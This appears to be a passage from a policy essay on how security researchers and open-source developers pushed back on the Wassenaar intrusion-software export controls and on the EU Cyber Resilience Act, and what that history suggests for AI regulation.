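The Commerce Department published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015), in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond work for the US government. The department said the controls covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks. It would normally have refused a licence for anything that could exploit a "zero-day", a flaw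 that has no fix yet.

The draft drew 264 public comments, which Wolf described as generally negative. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discuss flaws across many countries by email, in bug trackers and in person. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it. The department had said in its guidance that information about a flaw and its causes was not controlled, but Google thought it sometimes could be.

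Microsoft gave Congress a similar estimate. The company received over 1,000 vulnerability reports a year, and its lawyer Cristin Flynn Goodwin said each might require three to five licences before teams in different countries could work on it. At that rate, Microsoft would need 3,000 to 5,000 licences a year for routine repairs. She also described a German infrastructure operator that calls in an American firm to find an intruder on its network. The intruder could stay for weeks while the firm waited for permission to bring its tools.

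Iain Mulholland, an engineer at the software company VMware, pointed out that the licensing rules gave researchers a reason to post attacks on the internet, because published information did not need a licence. Criminals would then learn of a flaw at the same time as the company that had to fix it.

### Whether officials had consulted practitioners

State Department officials conceded at the hearing that the draft had "missed the mark". Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation to the Arrangement, said the negotiators had meant to control a narrow set of products and thought they had done so.

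Before agreeing to the control, the Commerce Department showed the idea to its technical advisory committees, made up of industry volunteers, and they did not object. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec replied that, to her knowledge, no cybersecurity companies sat on the committees at the time. She also understood that the committees had seen wording different from what the Arrangement adopted. Wolf said that the department did have a committee on cybersecurity then, and had more expertise by 2016.

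The two accounts could both be true if the committee included people who knew about computers but not about finding vulnerabilities. Either way, asking the committees did not reveal the problem. Wolf's staff began to worry while turning the agreed text into a regulation, and took the unusual step of publishing it as a draft for comment.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, largely blamed the American draft. It argued that the Commerce Department had gone much further than the Arrangement required, and that Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting. Officials also noted that 31 members had already adopted the control without apparent controversy. If the American draft were the only cause, the United States could have solved the problem by writing a better regulation.

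Mulholland disagreed. He thought the other countries had seen little harm because their security industries were smaller, and that a company like his would still need information from researchers abroad, whatever the American rules were. Symantec and other security companies also objected to the Arrangement's own wording. The browser flaw example supports them, because its problem comes from the 2013 text. But the American draft made the problem worse by removing exceptions that would have covered many products.

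The control also did little to stop Hacking Team, one of its intended targets, because a government can license the export of a product that the definition covers. Goodwin testified that Italy had licensed the company to export its software, and that the company's leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan.

### The renegotiation

In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had proposed eliminating the control on technology for developing intrusion software. Maurer (2016) quoted her letter in a briefing two days later and took the controversy as a sign that the process needed improvement.

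Two practitioners, Mulholland and Katie Moussouris (who runs the security company Luta Security), joined the technical talks that June. Moussouris writes in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, that they helped clarify the language so that it would not disrupt the defence of the internet. The other members rejected narrower wording in December 2016 but agreed to changes a year later.

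| Part of the control | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| "Intrusion software" | Evades monitoring or defeats protections, and either takes or changes data or redirects a program | Unchanged |
| Controlled products | Those designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Those designed to generate, command and control, or deliver it |
| Know-how for developing it | Controlled | Controlled, except when people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
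| Software that delivers updates | No specific exception | Excluded if it only provides basic updates that the system's owner has authorised |

"Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Texas can now send her explanation to Germany without a licence, although her program still counts as intrusion software.

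The practitioners therefore gained exemptions and narrower wording for the controlled products, but did not change the central definition. Pritzker's proposal to remove the control on technology also failed. Hinck noted at the time that the changes might not help legitimate security tools unrelated to disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident.

Bratus and colleagues had proposed a more fundamental change in 2014. They wanted to control "exfiltration software", which sends out other people's data without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This would have targeted spying more directly and exempted the researcher's calculator program. It would also have exempted weapons that only destroy data, which may have made the proposal less attractive to governments worried about more than surveillance. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*,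 Bratus (2015) argued that export officials like to judge a technology by what it can do because intent is hard to judge, but that this method fails for software.

### The American rule of 2021

The Commerce Department adopted the revised control in *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, 2021). It kept the definition of intrusion software and added a licence exception that allows exports to most countries, with limits for certain governments and for private customers in certain countries. The exception also depends on intended use, which the definition does not. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

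The department expected all exporters together to submit about 50 licence applications a year under the new entries for intrusion software, whereas Google and Microsoft had each predicted thousands under the 2015 draft. It extrapolated its figure roughly from general trade data. It expected 170 applications a year when surveillance equipment and related items were included, at a total annual cost of $2,520. That cost covers half an hour to complete each form, but not the time a company spends working out whether it needs a licence.

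The department received only 12 comments this time. Some researchers wanted broader exemptions because they also share attack methods to study them or to prevent future incidents, not just to repair a particular flaw. In its final rule, Federal Register (2022), the department declined to broaden the exemptions, saying that much of this activity was never controlled and that it would explain the limits in guidance. Another commenter warned that researchers would have to check whether foreign colleagues were working for a government. The department agreed that they sometimes would, but kept the requirement for national security reasons.

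Correcting the international text took four years, from December 2013 to December 2017. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The delay protected American researchers, because the control did not bind them until their government adopted it. But countries that had acted promptly had the flawed text in their laws for years.

### Other reasons for the change

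Practitioners provided the examples that made the problem clear. After the 2017 agreement, Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, thanked industry and the research community in comments to CyberScoop. But the same two experts were involved in the talks that failed in 2016, so technical advice alone was not enough.

The draft's critics also had powerful allies. In late 2015, 125 members of Congress signed a letter criticising it. The Department of Homeland Security wanted the government to reconsider the draft because it could slow the sharing of information about attacks. Wolf said that Commerce had worried, before publishing the draft, about its effect on the government's own security work. Large companies also had money at stake, and several of the loudest critics worked for them.

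Human rights groups also had reason to want a narrower control, as long as it still restricted sales to repressive governments. In joint comments on the draft, EFF (2015) and others documented abuses that such exports had made possible, but warned that the rule would also cover important research and testing tools. Their warning made it harder to dismiss criticism of the rule as an industry's attempt to avoid regulation.

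### Open-source software in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act began as a broader law on the security of nearly all software and connected devices on the European market. Security researchers and careful companies had long voluntarily practiced coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, the developer fixes it, and both publish the details. The Act requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, give researchers a contact address and provide security updates.

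The European Commission's September 2022 proposal exempted open-source software supplied outside a "commercial activity". But under one of its recitals, charging for technical support could count as commercial, and the proposal treated anyone who marketed software under their own name as a manufacturer, even if the software was free.

In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and other organisations objected to the proposal in an open letter, saying that lawmakers had heard too little from open-source developers. The Commission had, however, held a public consultation before writing the proposal. The Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language, warned that it could become liable for companies' products because they contained code it had given away.

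Open-source developers had raised a related objection to SB 1047, about who is responsible for models that strangers modify. European negotiators responded by creating a new legal category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations other than manufacturers that provide sustained support for particular open-source software intended for commercial use.

| Subject | 2022 proposal | Final text of 2024 |
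|---|---|---|
| Charging for technical support | Could make the software commercial | Could make it commercial if the price does more than recover costs |
| Donations | Not mentioned | Not commercial if the developer doesn't intend to make a profit |
| Foundations that support the software | No separate category | Stewards, with lighter duties |
| Highest fine for breaking the main security duties | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | The same for manufacturers; none for stewards |

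A nonprofit foundation with six employees might, for example, maintain a free encryption library that banks build into their apps, and charge the banks for technical support at cost. Under the proposal, the foundation might have been a manufacturer, which would have had to assess risks, prepare technical documents and show that the library met the Act's requirements. Under the final text, it is a steward. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain problems, while the banks are responsible for what they build. If the foundation also sells an enhanced version for profit, it is the manufacturer of that version.

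As well as exempting open-source developers, lawmakers narrowed what counts as commercial and defined a kind of organisation that the proposal had overlooked. Negotiators agreed on these changes in November 2023, 14 months after the proposal and before any of the duties applied. They could move faster than the Wassenaar members partly because Parliament and the member states were already amending the bill, and no single country could veto a change.

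Commercial interests probably helped here too. Manufacturers rely on free software in their products and would have suffered if its developers had withdrawn from Europe to avoid liability. Many large technology companies also fund the foundations that lobbied.

### Remaining objections and the reporting duties

Developers still find it hard to tell what counts as commercial activity. Only an organisation can be a steward, so an individual who profits from supporting her own project may be a manufacturer, with all the duties that carries. Volunteers also object to unpaid paperwork, because manufacturers must check the components they use, and some send maintainers long questionnaires about software they gave away with no promise of service.

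Security researchers had less success with the reporting rules. In October 2023, dozens of experts objected in another open letter that companies would have to report flaws to government bodies before fixing them. They warned that a collection of these reports would be valuable to spies and criminals, and that governments might use the flaws for surveillance. Lawmakers kept the duty but let national response teams delay sharing a report with other countries when there are good security reasons.

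The reporting duty has applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Companies must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. Reports go through one European platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Stewards' more limited reporting duties seem to begin only in December 2027, because the article containing them takes effect with the rest of the Act.

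Three months is too short to judge whether the reports help defenders or mainly take engineers away from repairs. Outsiders may have to wait, because the reports are confidential and ENISA's first study of trends in them isn't due until 2028. The trigger for reporting is clearer than the one in SB 53, because a company must report once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

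### How far the comparison applies to AI

In both cases, practitioners did best when part of the government shared their interest. American security agencies needed researchers to exchange information quickly, and European governments had little to gain from driving away free software. Practitioners who wanted European authorities to receive less information about unfixed flaws won only a safeguard. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that AI researchers may also need more than a good technical argument.

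Security researchers and open-source developers are also numerous, and many work outside the companies that the rules target. By 2015 Google had paid researchers from more than 30 countries for finding flaws. A legislator who doubted Google's account of the export rule could hear much the same objection from universities, digital rights groups and independent researchers, who had different interests.

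Far fewer people know how to train, test and secure a frontier AI model, and many of them work for the few companies that the laws cover. Even the independent experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice had to consult those companies. A company that calls a definition unworkable may be right, and may also benefit from the change it proposes.

AI companies' evidence is also harder to share. At the 2016 hearing, Mulholland held up the 40 lines of code for Heartbleed, a flaw that had endangered websites around the world. Any programmer could check what the code did. An AI company's objection may depend on test results or training methods that outside researchers can't examine without the company's permission.
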